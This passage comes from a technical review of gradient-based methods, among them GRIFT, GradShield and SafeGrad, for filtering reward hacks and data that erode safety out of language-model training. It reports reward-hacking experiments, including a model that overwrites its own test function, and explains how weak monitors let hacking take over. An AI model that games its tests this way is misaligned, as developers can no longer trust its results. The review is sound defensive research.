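Rescaling every fingerprint to unit length stops gradient size from directly affecting the score. Wang, Pham and colleagues also compared hacks with honest responses on gradient size and word count, and found no consistent difference. On BigMath at step 5, for example, hacks averaged 299 words and honest responses 288, with average gradient sizes of 0.23 and 0.24. At step 10, the hacks were slightly shorter but had larger gradients, averaging 0.27 compared with 0.22. Judging by the spread of the values, gradient size alone would have an AUC of roughly 0.65 at that step. Size is too weak and inconsistent a signal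 to explain GRIFT's results.

Using only five layers also seems to have helped. On AR-LSAT, F1 was 83 percent at step 5, compared with 73 percent when the adapters covered every layer. This doesn't show that the five layers would capture a different kind of hack.

The missing fluency baseline matters more. A response with reasoning distorted to reach a planted answer may contain steps to which the model assigns low probability, and GRIFT might be detecting those. This would still be useful for this hack, but it might not help with one that the model writes fluently. Each response's average log-probability would be an easy way to check, since the gradient calculation already produces it.

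Problem difficulty may also be a confound. In the counterfactual test, a response counts as honest if the model can solve the problem despite a wrong hint, which mostly happens with easy problems, and as a hack if the model fails without the correct hint, which mostly happens with hard ones. GRIFT clusters responses to many problems, so it could score well by separating easy problems from hard ones. The similar lengths of the two groups count somewhat against this, because models usually write more about harder problems. Nautiyal ruled out this explanation by comparing only responses to the same prompt, and GRIFT's results would be more convincing with the same restriction.

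But BehaviorTrace doesn't refute GRIFT. The word it planted is a tiny part of each response, while bad reasoning can affect most of a response, so averaging over the whole response should hide less of the bad reasoning. Nautiyal also tested a model that already showed the behaviour in most of its responses. GRIFT also fails in that situation and does best before hacking dominates, so the two sets of results partly agree.

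Both studies used small models. Nautiyal's had 1.5 billion parameters, and those used to test GRIFT had 3 or 4 billion. BehaviorTrace, the work of one independent researcher, covers one algorithm and one artificial behaviour, which a simple text search could find. It shows that these confounds can occur, but not how often. GRIFT's loopholes in mathematics and code are also artificial, because every prompt contained a correct answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues, who designed both set-ups, expect real loopholes to be subtler.

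GRIFT's training results are stronger evidence for the method than its detection scores, because the filtered data produced better models. But training on clearer reasoning or easier problems might also have improved accuracy. The results suggest that gradient direction reflects some difference between hacks and honest solutions, but they don't establish that this difference is the hacking itself.

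### No test inside the training loop

No published experiment has used a gradient reference built from hacks to remove rollouts at every step of reinforcement learning. GRIFT filtered the data once, between two stages of training, and the second stage was ordinary fine-tuning. BehaviorTrace analysed runs but didn't filter them.

Several methods come close, but each lacks part of the combination. Shu and colleagues filter rollouts by their gradients at every step, using good solutions as the reference. Deng and colleagues use clean data to restrict the whole update. The filter in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* runs inside the training loop but relies on a monitor's verdicts. Moya and colleagues check some accepted responses for correctness and use the results to correct the whole update. In a language model, this led to fewer wrong responses that earned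 a reward and more correct ones.

Other methods use activations. *From Rebound to Remedy* scores each rollout along a direction associated with taking shortcuts. *GeoAlign* compares high-reward rollouts with the rest of the batch during training and uses other rollouts for the same prompt to replace any that point in a very different direction. It improved results when the reward was noisy, but it has no examples of hacks to compare with and, like LOOM, relies on most of the batch being good.

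Using GRIFT in the training loop would require labels at every step. Each step of the AR-LSAT experiment used 256 responses, so labelling 32 of them each time would mean inspecting an eighth of all the training data, and a developer might prefer to spend that time on better checks. Reusing labels from earlier steps would take less effort, but would work only if each cluster still represented the same kind of response.

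K-means also returns two clusters even when there are no hacks. GRIFT labels the cluster with fewer honest responses as hacking, even if nearly all the responses in both are honest. It would therefore discard good data from a clean batch, so an online version would need a rule for when to remove nothing.

Speed could also be an obstacle. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average of 2.82 minutes per response. At that rate, scoring a batch of 256 one at a time would take about 12 hours. That seems too slow for a method they ran on many responses at several checkpoints, so the figure may cover more than one response. Computing the gradients needn't take long, since other researchers have computed compressed gradients for dozens of examples per second on one GPU.

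## Thresholds and false positives

The filter's fourth assumption is that some threshold removes enough of the harmful signal without discarding too much good data. How much a threshold's errors matter depends on how common bad examples are, which developers seldom know in advance.

### How rarity lowers precision

Take again the filter that catches 80 percent of bad rollouts and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. Let b be the share of rollouts that are bad, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Then:

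precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The table applies this filter to 10,000 rollouts.

| Share of rollouts that are bad | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Precision | F1 | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 71% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 86% | 17% |

A filter with low precision can still keep most of the good data. When 1 percent of rollouts are bad, the filter discards about six good ones for each bad one but keeps 95 percent of the good ones. The loss is more serious if the false positives include the most useful rollouts, such as the few that solve a hard problem in an unusual way. Many bad rollouts can also get through when precision is high. In the last row, nearly everything the filter removes is bad, but it misses 1,000 bad rollouts.

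If only 1 percent of all rollouts are bad, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8 percent, with the same recall, for half of the flagged rollouts to be bad.

### What AUC and F1 leave out

The AUC summarises a filter's ranking over all thresholds, but a working filter uses only one. Two filters with the same AUC can differ greatly at that threshold. Suppose filter A ranks 60 percent of the bad examples above every good one and scatters the rest randomly among the good ones. Filter B ranks every bad example above the lowest 60 percent of good ones, but mixes them randomly with the other 40 percent. Both have an AUC of 0.8. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, A catches about 60 percent of the bad examples and B catches 2.5 percent.

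The filter in the table is also more accurate than it may sound. If the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80 percent of bad examples at a 5 percent false positive rate requires an AUC of about 0.96. The best AUC that Reddy and colleagues found for separating insecure from secure code was 0.865. Under the same assumption, a filter with that AUC would catch about 47 percent of bad examples at the same false positive rate.

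F1 also depends on how common bad examples are, which made the results of Wang, Pham and colleagues hard to interpret. In the table, F1 rises from 3 to 86 percent as bad examples become more common, although the filter stays the same.

Papers on gradient filters tend to report these measures, or the safety of the final model, instead of a false positive rate. Reddy and colleagues report no such rate for their filtered dataset and would have trouble defining one, because nobody knows which harmless-looking examples in Tulu 3 weaken safety. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR paper on filtering fine-tuning data, doesn't report one either, although the researchers planted the harmful examples themselves and could have counted the false positives.

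The published counts for two of the earlier tests are enough to calculate the false positive rate. Pan and colleagues removed 100 of about 41,800 examples, and 49 of those removed were acceptable, a false positive rate of 0.12 percent. The filter caught about half of the unsafe examples. The rate is low partly because so few examples were removed. If all 100 had been acceptable, it would still have been only 0.24 percent. In Li and colleagues' test on Llama 2, removing the 250 examples that LESS ranked highest would discard 4 percent of the ordinary data and catch 24 percent of the harmful data.

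### Four simple rules

The simplest rule removes every example whose cosine is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.1. But typical cosines vary with the model, the reference and the behaviour. The lists that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments had an average cosine of 0.05 with the harmful answers, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep most of them. Hu, Huang and colleagues add that customers send very different datasets to companies offering fine-tuning, so one fixed threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

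A threshold of zero has a clearer meaning, since the sign of the score predicts whether a small step helps or harms. Shu and colleagues use this rule, and the share of rollouts it removes grows as training continues. Training stops when no rollout in the buffer has a positive score, which they present as built-in early stopping that also saves computing time. But scores near zero are mostly noise, so when a model has little left to learn from the reference, the rule could remove many harmless rollouts and stop training even if nothing was wrong.

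Hu and colleagues tested IIF, their filter for reinforcement learning, by removing 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the records with negative scores in each round, starting with the lowest. Removing half worked best in some of the simpler environments. They link the weaker results of removing all of them to the way examples interact. The effects of examples don't simply add up, so a record that looks harmful alone may do no harm once others are gone.

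A third rule removes a fixed share of the data, such as the 20 percent that Reddy and colleagues remove. This avoids choosing a cutoff score but requires guessing how much of the data is bad. If only 5 percent is harmful, removing 20 percent discards about 16 percent of the good examples, even with a perfect ranking.

The fourth rule removes the same share from each batch, using a quantile of that batch's scores as the threshold. The threshold therefore adjusts when all scores rise or fall together during training. However, the rule must remove something from every batch, even one with no bad examples. If 1 percent of examples are bad, about 28 percent of random batches of 128 contain none.

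### When the number of bad examples changes

Both quota rules work badly in reinforcement learning because a hack can go from rare to dominant within a few dozen steps, which makes a quota too large at first and too small later.

A threshold calibrated on clean data adjusts better than a fixed one. The developer scores examples known to be good with the current model and chooses a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. If the threshold is the fifth-highest score among 99 clean examples, a new good example from the same distribution has a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. A false positive rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 clean examples.

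The table compares two filters on a batch of 200 rollouts. One ranks the rollouts perfectly and removes the top 10 percent. The other uses a calibrated threshold that catches 80 percent of the bad rollouts with a false positive rate of 5 percent.

| Bad rollouts in the batch | Quota: good removed | Quota: bad kept | Calibrated: good removed | Calibrated: bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
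| 2 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 5 | 20 |

The quota is better only when it matches the number of bad rollouts. When half the batch is bad, the quota leaves 80 bad rollouts in the update even if the ranking is perfect.

Calibration can also help show whether a batch contains anything to remove. A threshold set to flag 5% of clean rollouts would flag about 10 in a clean batch of 200. If it flags 11, the batch may well be clean, and the filter could leave it unchanged. If it flags 40, most of the roughly 30 extra rollouts are probably bad.

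Suitable clean data is hard to find. If the clean examples are long essays and the training data includes short answers, the short answers may exceed the threshold simply because they are short. In reinforcement learning, the clean rollouts have to come from a recent version of the model, and someone has to check them. Calibration also doesn't measure recall, so a useless score can still have a false positive rate of exactly 5 percent. Hu, Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to set aside and label part of every customer's dataset, so they use a method that needs no labels.

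### GradShield's adaptive threshold

GradShield measures a model's safety by the first word of its reply to a harmful request. Safe replies usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot", and harmful ones often begin with "Sure". The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The safety measure is:

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A training example z then gets the harmfulness score:

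score(z) = u(z) · ∇S

Here u(z) is the example's gradient after any rescaling by the optimiser. A training step moves the parameters by −ηu(z), so a positive score predicts that S will fall and the model will become more likely to comply.

The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so ∇S is the gradient of the loss on "Sure" minus the gradient of the loss on "I". This is the harmful-minus-safe direction that He and colleagues used, but with one-token answers.

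Hu, Huang and colleagues used a single harmful request to compute ∇S. They tested this choice by scoring 500 examples with each of ten requests. The scores from one request correlated at 0.92 with the average from the other nine. Scoring a dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning over it.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data and test its safety. If it passes, stop without filtering.
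2. If it fails, score every example with the original model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, treat the two curves as two groups and put the threshold at the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, put it two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Remove the examples above the threshold, fine-tune the original model again on the rest, and repeat the safety test.
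5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold by fitting the curves again to the remaining examples. If it is safe but has not learned the task well enough, raise the threshold. After a set number of failures, reject the dataset.

The first step prevents false positives in clean datasets that pass the safety test, because those datasets never reach the third step. The third step would remove some examples even from a clean dataset, since about 2.3 percent of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above its mean.

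The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on a mix of 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries. The harmful examples came from three sources: explicit answers to harmful requests, milder toxic conversations, and "identity shift" examples with no openly harmful content. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, measured on 100 requests. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the data instead of removing anything.

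| Harmful data | No defence | OpenAI's moderation filter | Llama Guard | SafeInstr | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit answers | 98 | 75 | 7 | 93 | 1 |
| Toxic conversations | 16 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Identity shift | 75 | 29 | 53 | 8 | 1 |

GradShield most clearly outperforms the two content filters on identity shift, where the text contains little for them to detect. On the toxic conversations, SafeInstr and another method that adds safety examples did better than GradShield.

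The first threshold fails when harmful examples are very common. In another experiment, the dataset stayed at 1,000 examples while the share of harmful ones varied.

| Harmful share | Attack success without a filter | After one threshold | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | – |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | – |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

The quality of the summaries barely changed in any of these tests, but GradShield could still have removed hundreds of good examples. Without a filter, quality was almost the same when the data contained only 100 summaries (0.51) as when it contained 900 (0.52).

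GradShield depends on a reliable safety test and on being able to restart training from the original model. Both are harder to arrange in reinforcement learning, because restarting also means sampling new rollouts. An online filter could still fit the two curves to each batch, but it would have fewer scores and no finished model to test.

### How much of Tulu 3 to remove

Reddy and colleagues removed different shares of Tulu 3 to test the effect of increasing the quota. They trained Llama 3.2 1B three times on each version and attacked the models with GCG. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

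| Share removed | Gradient filter | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

With the gradient filter, the attack became less successful as the quota rose to 20 percent. Removing another 20 percent undid the whole improvement. Reddy and colleagues suggest that both filters eventually run out of damaging data to remove and begin removing examples that support safety. They conclude that the gradient filter finds about twice as much damaging data as the judge, because its best quota is twice as large.

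This is plausible, but five quotas on one small model can't locate the best one precisely. The differences at 5 and 10 percent could also be due to chance. The sweep has no random-removal control at 40 percent, so part of the rise could come from training on less varied data. A developer would have to repeat much of this work to find the best quota for another dataset, because the scores alone don't show where the benefit ends.

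### Refusals among the removed examples

The gradient filter wrongly removed some refusals, including a plain "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request" in answer to a request for help sharing illegal pornography. The judge made similar mistakes, removing 33 percent of WildJailbreak and 44 percent of WildGuardMix, the two subsets of safety data, compared with 39 and 41 percent for the gradient filter. The judge's input includes the request as well as the answer, so a harmful request can lead it to give a proper refusal a bad rating.

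The gradient filter kept some refusals. In one, the assistant declines a request about dogfighting and then suggests legal ways to spend time with dogs. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21 percent shorter than the kept ones, so the filter may be reacting to brief answers as well as to the topic. It also removed a conversation in which the user writes "hi" and the assistant offers to help.

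Short refusals may not all be false positives, because a dataset can contain more of them than the model needs. SafeTulu made models harder to attack despite losing so many of them, but losing still more could explain why the attack rate rose at 40 percent. A simple test would be to exempt the two safety subsets from the filter and train again. Reddy and colleagues have released a tool that can filter chosen subsets, so other researchers could run it.

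### Harm spread thinly over many examples

A threshold applied to each example separately can miss harm that is spread across many examples. Suppose 10,000 examples have gradients of length one, each with a cosine of 0.02 with the harmful reference. Together they push the model 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 units along the reference, as far as 200 perfectly aligned examples would. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would remove all 200 aligned examples but none of the 10,000.

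Something similar seems to happen with sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied models that answer a factual question correctly and then change the answer when the user objects. OLMo 3 7B did this 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent after, though the training data contained no clear case of the behaviour. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples had a user making a factual correction, and in those, both the chosen and rejected answers complied with a reasonable request.

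The cause appears to be the difference between the models that wrote the answers. For much of the data, a large model wrote every chosen answer and a small, far less sycophantic one wrote every rejected answer. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

Blank and colleagues then tried to filter the data by comparing the activations for each pair with the change in activations that training had caused. Removing up to 60,000 of the best matches did not reduce sycophancy. In an earlier test on a different behaviour, the same method had reduced that behaviour by 63 percent by removing 30,000 examples, and had outperformed gradient-based filters.

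The study didn't test a gradient filter on sycophancy, so such a filter might detect something that the activations didn't show. But training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so any filter that leaves that many typical pairs in the data is likely to fail. Changing how the data is made looks more promising, for instance by choosing pairs of models that are about equally sycophantic.

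Other evidence suggests that sycophancy isn't always spread so evenly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that pressure to agree with users is localised in three human preference datasets, and that its strength depends on the subject and on whether the user is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that much of the behaviour comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often adds little. The even spread may therefore occur only in data where one model writes all the chosen answers.

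### Checking the whole batch

Adding gradients can reveal a weak signal that they share. For example, 128 unit-length gradients might each have a cosine of 0.02 with the reference, with the rest of each gradient pointing in a random direction. Along the reference, they add up to 128 × 0.02 = 2.56. The random parts partly cancel and add up to only about √128 = 11.3. The cosine of the total is about 0.22, well above a threshold of 0.1 that no single example reaches.

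Real gradients also share harmless directions, such as the one for learning the task, so the effect will usually be smaller. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data and the gradient of a safety objective. It was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 when half was, and −0.16 when all of it was. The total gradient therefore reflects the share of harmful data, but to interpret such small values, a developer would need to compare them with values from clean batches.

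A batch check has the opposite weakness to a threshold on single examples, because it can miss one bad example among many harmless ones. If 127 examples have a cosine of 0.02 with a safety reference and one has a cosine of −1, the total along the reference is still positive, at 1.54, so the check detects no conflict. A threshold on single examples would easily catch the bad one, so the two checks work best together.

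### Removing part of a gradient

Dropping an example discards everything the model could have learned from it. Down-weighting it is milder, and the score can set the weight. In Shu and colleagues' tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, weighting the kept rollouts by their scores worked better than weighting them equally. But weights can't correct harm spread evenly across examples, because if every example has the same score, they all get the same weight and the direction of the update doesn't change.

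SafeGrad changes the direction itself. At each step, it computes the gradient of the user's batch, g_user, and the gradient of a safety objective, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, it subtracts the conflicting part:

g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe

Suppose g_user is (3, −1) and g_safe is (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, and the formula gives (3, 0). The model still learns along the first parameter, and to first order the user's data no longer worsens the safety objective. SafeGrad then adds g_safe to the update, so every step also trains the model to keep its predictions on a small set of harmful requests close to those of the original model.

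Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples from a sentiment task mixed with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful requests.

| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

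SafeGrad did not require an estimate of how much of the data was harmful, as a quota does, and 20 safety examples were enough. Accuracy on the sentiment task averaged 93.7 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that SafeGrad took nearly four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. A version with a simpler safety objective reduced the computation to twice that of ordinary fine-tuning, but 11.7 percent of its responses were unsafe when a fifth of the data was harmful.

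It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from removing the conflicting part. SafeInstr also trains on safety examples, but SafeGrad gives them far more weight because it adds their gradient at every step. Even when all the data is harmful, the cosine is −0.16, so the conflicting part accounts for less than 3 percent of the gradient's squared length. The rest stays in the update, including whatever the model learns from the harmful answers that doesn't affect the safety examples.

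That small share also makes false positives less damaging here. If the gradient of a clean batch has a cosine of −0.02 by chance, the subtraction removes 0.04 percent of its squared length, whereas dropping the batch would remove all of it.

### Screening or penalties

In reinforcement learning, a developer can penalise a flagged rollout instead of screening it out of the update. The penalty lowers the rollout's reward, so the update makes similar rollouts less likely.

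A 2025 benchmark of reward-hacking interventions compared the two responses to a flag. Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tests its code. Without intervention, the model exploited the loophole in 79 percent of its test responses. None of the monitors used gradient similarity, so the benchmark is evidence only about what to do with a flag.

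With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. The researchers then lowered the monitor's accuracy by flipping some of its labels. At 90 percent accuracy, hacking averaged 15 percent with penalties because it took over in one of the three runs. At 70 percent accuracy, penalties still suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they reduced the model's programming ability more.

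The outcome depended on more than the detector's accuracy. Penalties based on a linear probe that was about 80 percent accurate during training kept the hacking rate at zero, but screening with the same probe let hacking take over in one run. A language model judge was only about 50 percent accurate, but it caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacks. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, while screening with it let hacking take over in two of three runs. When hacks are rare, 50 percent accuracy means that the judge wrongly flagged about half of the honest rollouts, and the models learned much less programming.

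Penalties are stronger than screening because they train the model away from the hack, while screening only avoids reinforcing it. This also makes their false positives more harmful, since penalising a good solution teaches the model to avoid good work, whereas screening it out only loses one useful example. At equal monitor strength, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher on programming than those trained with penalties.

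Screening had a further problem when false positives were common. In one run, the monitor eventually removed more than half of the rollouts. The few hacks it missed then made up a large part of the remaining update, and hacking spread quickly.

A penalty can also fail because it is too small. In the benchmark, a successful hack earned 3.5 points, an honest failure earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor misses a tenth of the hacks, the average hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, which is more than an honest failure earns. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points to make hacking the worse choice, or about 4.3 points if the monitor missed three in ten. But a larger penalty takes more points from every good solution that the monitor flags by mistake.

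## How the reference direction goes out of date

The filter's fifth assumption is that the reference direction stays valid as the model changes. But the same reference examples have a different gradient after every training step, which causes reference drift. If r_old is the reference set's gradient at the start of training and r_new is its gradient in the current model, the cosine between them measures how far the direction has turned:

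cosine = (r_old · r_new) / (|r_old| |r_new|)

Suppose the direction has turned by 60 degrees, from (1, 0) to about (0.5, 0.87), and the filter removes every example with a cosine above 0.6.

| Example's gradient | Cosine with the old direction | Cosine with the new direction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The example that matches the new direction perfectly scores only 0.5 against the old one, so it passes the filter. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it, but would also remove the example with gradient (0.5, −0.87), even though training on that example would now make the bad behaviour less likely. Both examples score 0.5 against the old direction, so no threshold can separate them.

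Real cosines are much smaller. A turn of 60 degrees would typically halve a cosine of 0.05 to 0.025, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

Recomputing the gradient doesn't help when the reference examples are outdated. For instance, if a model has switched from overwriting its tests to looking up the expected outputs, reference programs that overwrite their tests may be of little use for detecting the new behavior.

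### A signal that appears after the damage

Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with two misaligned models and with the original versions of both. Other researchers had produced the misaligned models by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the insecure examples. The references were the misaligned models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

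| Model computing the gradients | Model that wrote the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

In the original Mistral model, insecure code usually scored lower than secure code, so a filter would have tended to remove the wrong examples. This is a serious problem for prevention, because a developer who wants to keep a behaviour out of a model starts with the original model, and the signal was strong only after the model had learned the behaviour.

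A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose parameter s sets the strength of a harmful persona, u links the persona to writing code, and v links it to giving advice. The tendency to write insecure code is u × s, and the tendency to give harmful advice is v × s. In the order (s, u, v), the directions that increase these tendencies are:

insecure code: (u, s, 0)

harmful advice: (v, 0, s)

The dot product of the two gradients is uv. If s and v are 1 and u is 0, the cosine is zero and the insecure code looks harmless. Training on it raises u. Once u is positive, further training on this code also raises s, which makes harmful advice more likely. At u = 1, the cosine is 0.5. An online filter could detect the overlap as it grows, but at u = 0.1 the cosine is only 0.07.

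The evidence for a late signal comes mainly from Mistral. Qwen's AUC rose only from 0.552 to 0.604, and an untuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters already reached 0.590. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples they were scoring, but not on the secure ones. Part of the separation may therefore come from the models having already seen the insecure examples, whereas a working filter has to score new ones. Holding some of the insecure code out of fine-tuning would have tested this.

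### An earlier comparison of gradients

Gradients can distinguish some kinds of data before a model becomes misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients in the original Qwen model for two sets of 400 requests, both answered with insecure code. The requests in the second set gave a legitimate purpose for the flaws, such as testing a security scanner. Only fine-tuning on the first set causes emergent misalignment. Gradients within each set tended to align, but gradients from different sets were often orthogonal or opposed.

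Giordani first subtracted the average of all the gradients, which exaggerates the contrast. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which have a cosine of −1. The comparison also covered only one layer, and Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could explain the result.

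He also didn't compare either set with harmful answers to unrelated questions. The gradients separated the two sets, but they didn't show which one would cause broader harm. His result is therefore compatible with the weak signal that Reddy and colleagues found in the original models.

### When an old reference still works

Reddy and colleagues' general safety filter seems to conflict with their own result. They computed its scores once, with a small untuned model, yet it still helped when four other models trained for about 2,300 steps. They suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful behaviour is less direct than the general safety signal, and so depends more on the particular model and its state.

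This is plausible but untested. The general filter may also respond to features such as short, compliant answers, which probably affect many chat models in similar ways.

Paulo and colleagues found that models agree only partly on which bad advice does the most damage. Scores from training runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When they filtered the training data for OLMo 3 7B, scores from Qwen and Llama models generally worked less well than OLMo's own. A reference can therefore be reused more safely for a new training run of the same model than for a different model.

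### Influence changes during training

Even an up-to-date score describes only an example's current effect. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the features of eight plants and animals. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. At first, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog interfered with learning about the sparrow.

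Retraining without the dog confirmed the pattern. The researchers also tested leaving examples out only during short periods, and this had the largest effect when an example's estimated influence peaked.

They explain these changes with a statistical model in which training moves from one type of solution to another. Let π be the probability of the new solution, and let a and b be the changes in two examples' losses between the solutions. The transition adds this term to the covariance of the two losses:

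π(1 − π)ab

A positive covariance means that learning one example helps with the other. If both losses fall by 2, the term is 1 halfway through the transition and 0.36 when π reaches 0.9. If one loss falls by 2 and the other rises by 2, the term is −1 halfway through. Influence can therefore peak during a transition or change sign. The derivation describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary gradient training is incomplete.

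They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. Very early in training, learning about opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model learn about closing ones, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere with each other. Influence between tokens in repeated patterns started to grow after about 128 steps and peaked around step 30,000.

These experiments studied simple categories and text structure in models trained from scratch, so they don't show that harmful influence changes sign during fine-tuning. They do show why a single score can mislead, since an example may be harmless at the start and harmful later. Matlin and colleagues similarly argue that the value of pre-training data depends on the checkpoint, the rest of the training mixture and the remaining budget.

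### Refreshing or combining references

The simplest remedy is to recompute the reference with the current model, as Shu and colleagues, *GradAlign* and Hu and colleagues do in each round. The time this takes depends on the size of the reference set. At the speed Reddy and colleagues report, processing their 43,469 unsafe answers would take nearly three minutes on eight GPUs. Doing so at each of 2,297 training steps would add about 108 hours, or about 65 minutes if done every hundred steps. A larger model would take longer, but a reference set of only ten answers would be quick to refresh.

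References based on reinforcement learning take more compute per example because the model has to generate new answers. *GradAlign* samples more answers for each validation problem than for each training problem to make the reference less noisy. Jia and colleagues' implementation of LearnAlign uses less compute because it selects half of the problems once, after a warm-up period, but its scores then go out of date during the rest of training.

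A developer can also keep reference directions from several checkpoints, in case a behaviour is visible only at certain stages. This adds little computation, since the software can compare the same example gradient with every stored direction. However, averaging the scores can cancel them out, as when an example scores 0.2 against one direction and −0.2 against another. Lee and colleagues warn of similar cancellation in methods such as TracIn, which add up influence over training. Using the highest score avoids cancellation but produces more false positives. If five directions each wrongly flagged 5 percent of good examples independently, together they would flag about 23 percent.

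### A model trained to misbehave

A developer could instead create a misaligned model on purpose, use it to score the data, then discard it. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, and computed the gradients at its last checkpoint. They then retrained the original model without the highest-scoring 20 percent of the examples.

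The researchers trained 12 models for each filtering experiment. The filter lowered the share of misaligned answers from about 45 to 40 percent. Removing 20 percent of the data at random barely changed the share, while removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. The improvement was small partly because all the data was bad advice, so the filter could remove only the worst of it.

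Scores from a misaligned model helped when training a fresh copy, so a developer could use them to avoid the problem of the signal arriving late. This requires an extra training run, which the developer may have to repeat for each new model, and works only for behaviours the developer knows how to induce. It also suits fixed datasets better than reinforcement learning, where the fresh copy produces new rollouts that have no stored scores.

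The activation filters that Kowal and colleagues tested use only the original model, so they avoid the extra run, but they are less reliable across domains. Kowal and colleagues call for a more systematic comparison of original and fine-tuned models, which would also help show how often the gradient signal appears late.

### If the current model is already compromised

Recomputing the reference direction can make it worse if the model has already learned the bad behaviour. Giordani found that the average log-probability of the insecure code rose from −105 in the original Qwen model to −18 in the misaligned one, while that of ordinary code rose less, from −91 to −39. As a model gets better at predicting bad examples, less of their gradient concerns the bad behaviour.

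Suppose a reference gradient is (4, 1), where the first component represents harmful content and the second represents writing style. If the model learns the content well enough to reduce the first component by 90 percent but learns none of the style, the gradient becomes (0.4, 1). Its direction has turned by 54 degrees and now mostly represents style.

A reference built from the model's own harmful answers weakens for a related reason. Let P be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The average gradient of the log-probability of its harmful answers equals the gradient of log P. If a single parameter x controls this probability, with P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then:

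d log P / dx = 1 − P

The signal falls from 0.99 when 1 percent of answers are harmful to 0.1 when 90 percent are, because harmful answers then contrast little with the rest. Paulo and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time, which left plenty of contrast.

A compromised model can't change the text of human-written solutions, so they are a safer source than the model's own rewarded rollouts.

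### Keeping training close to an early direction

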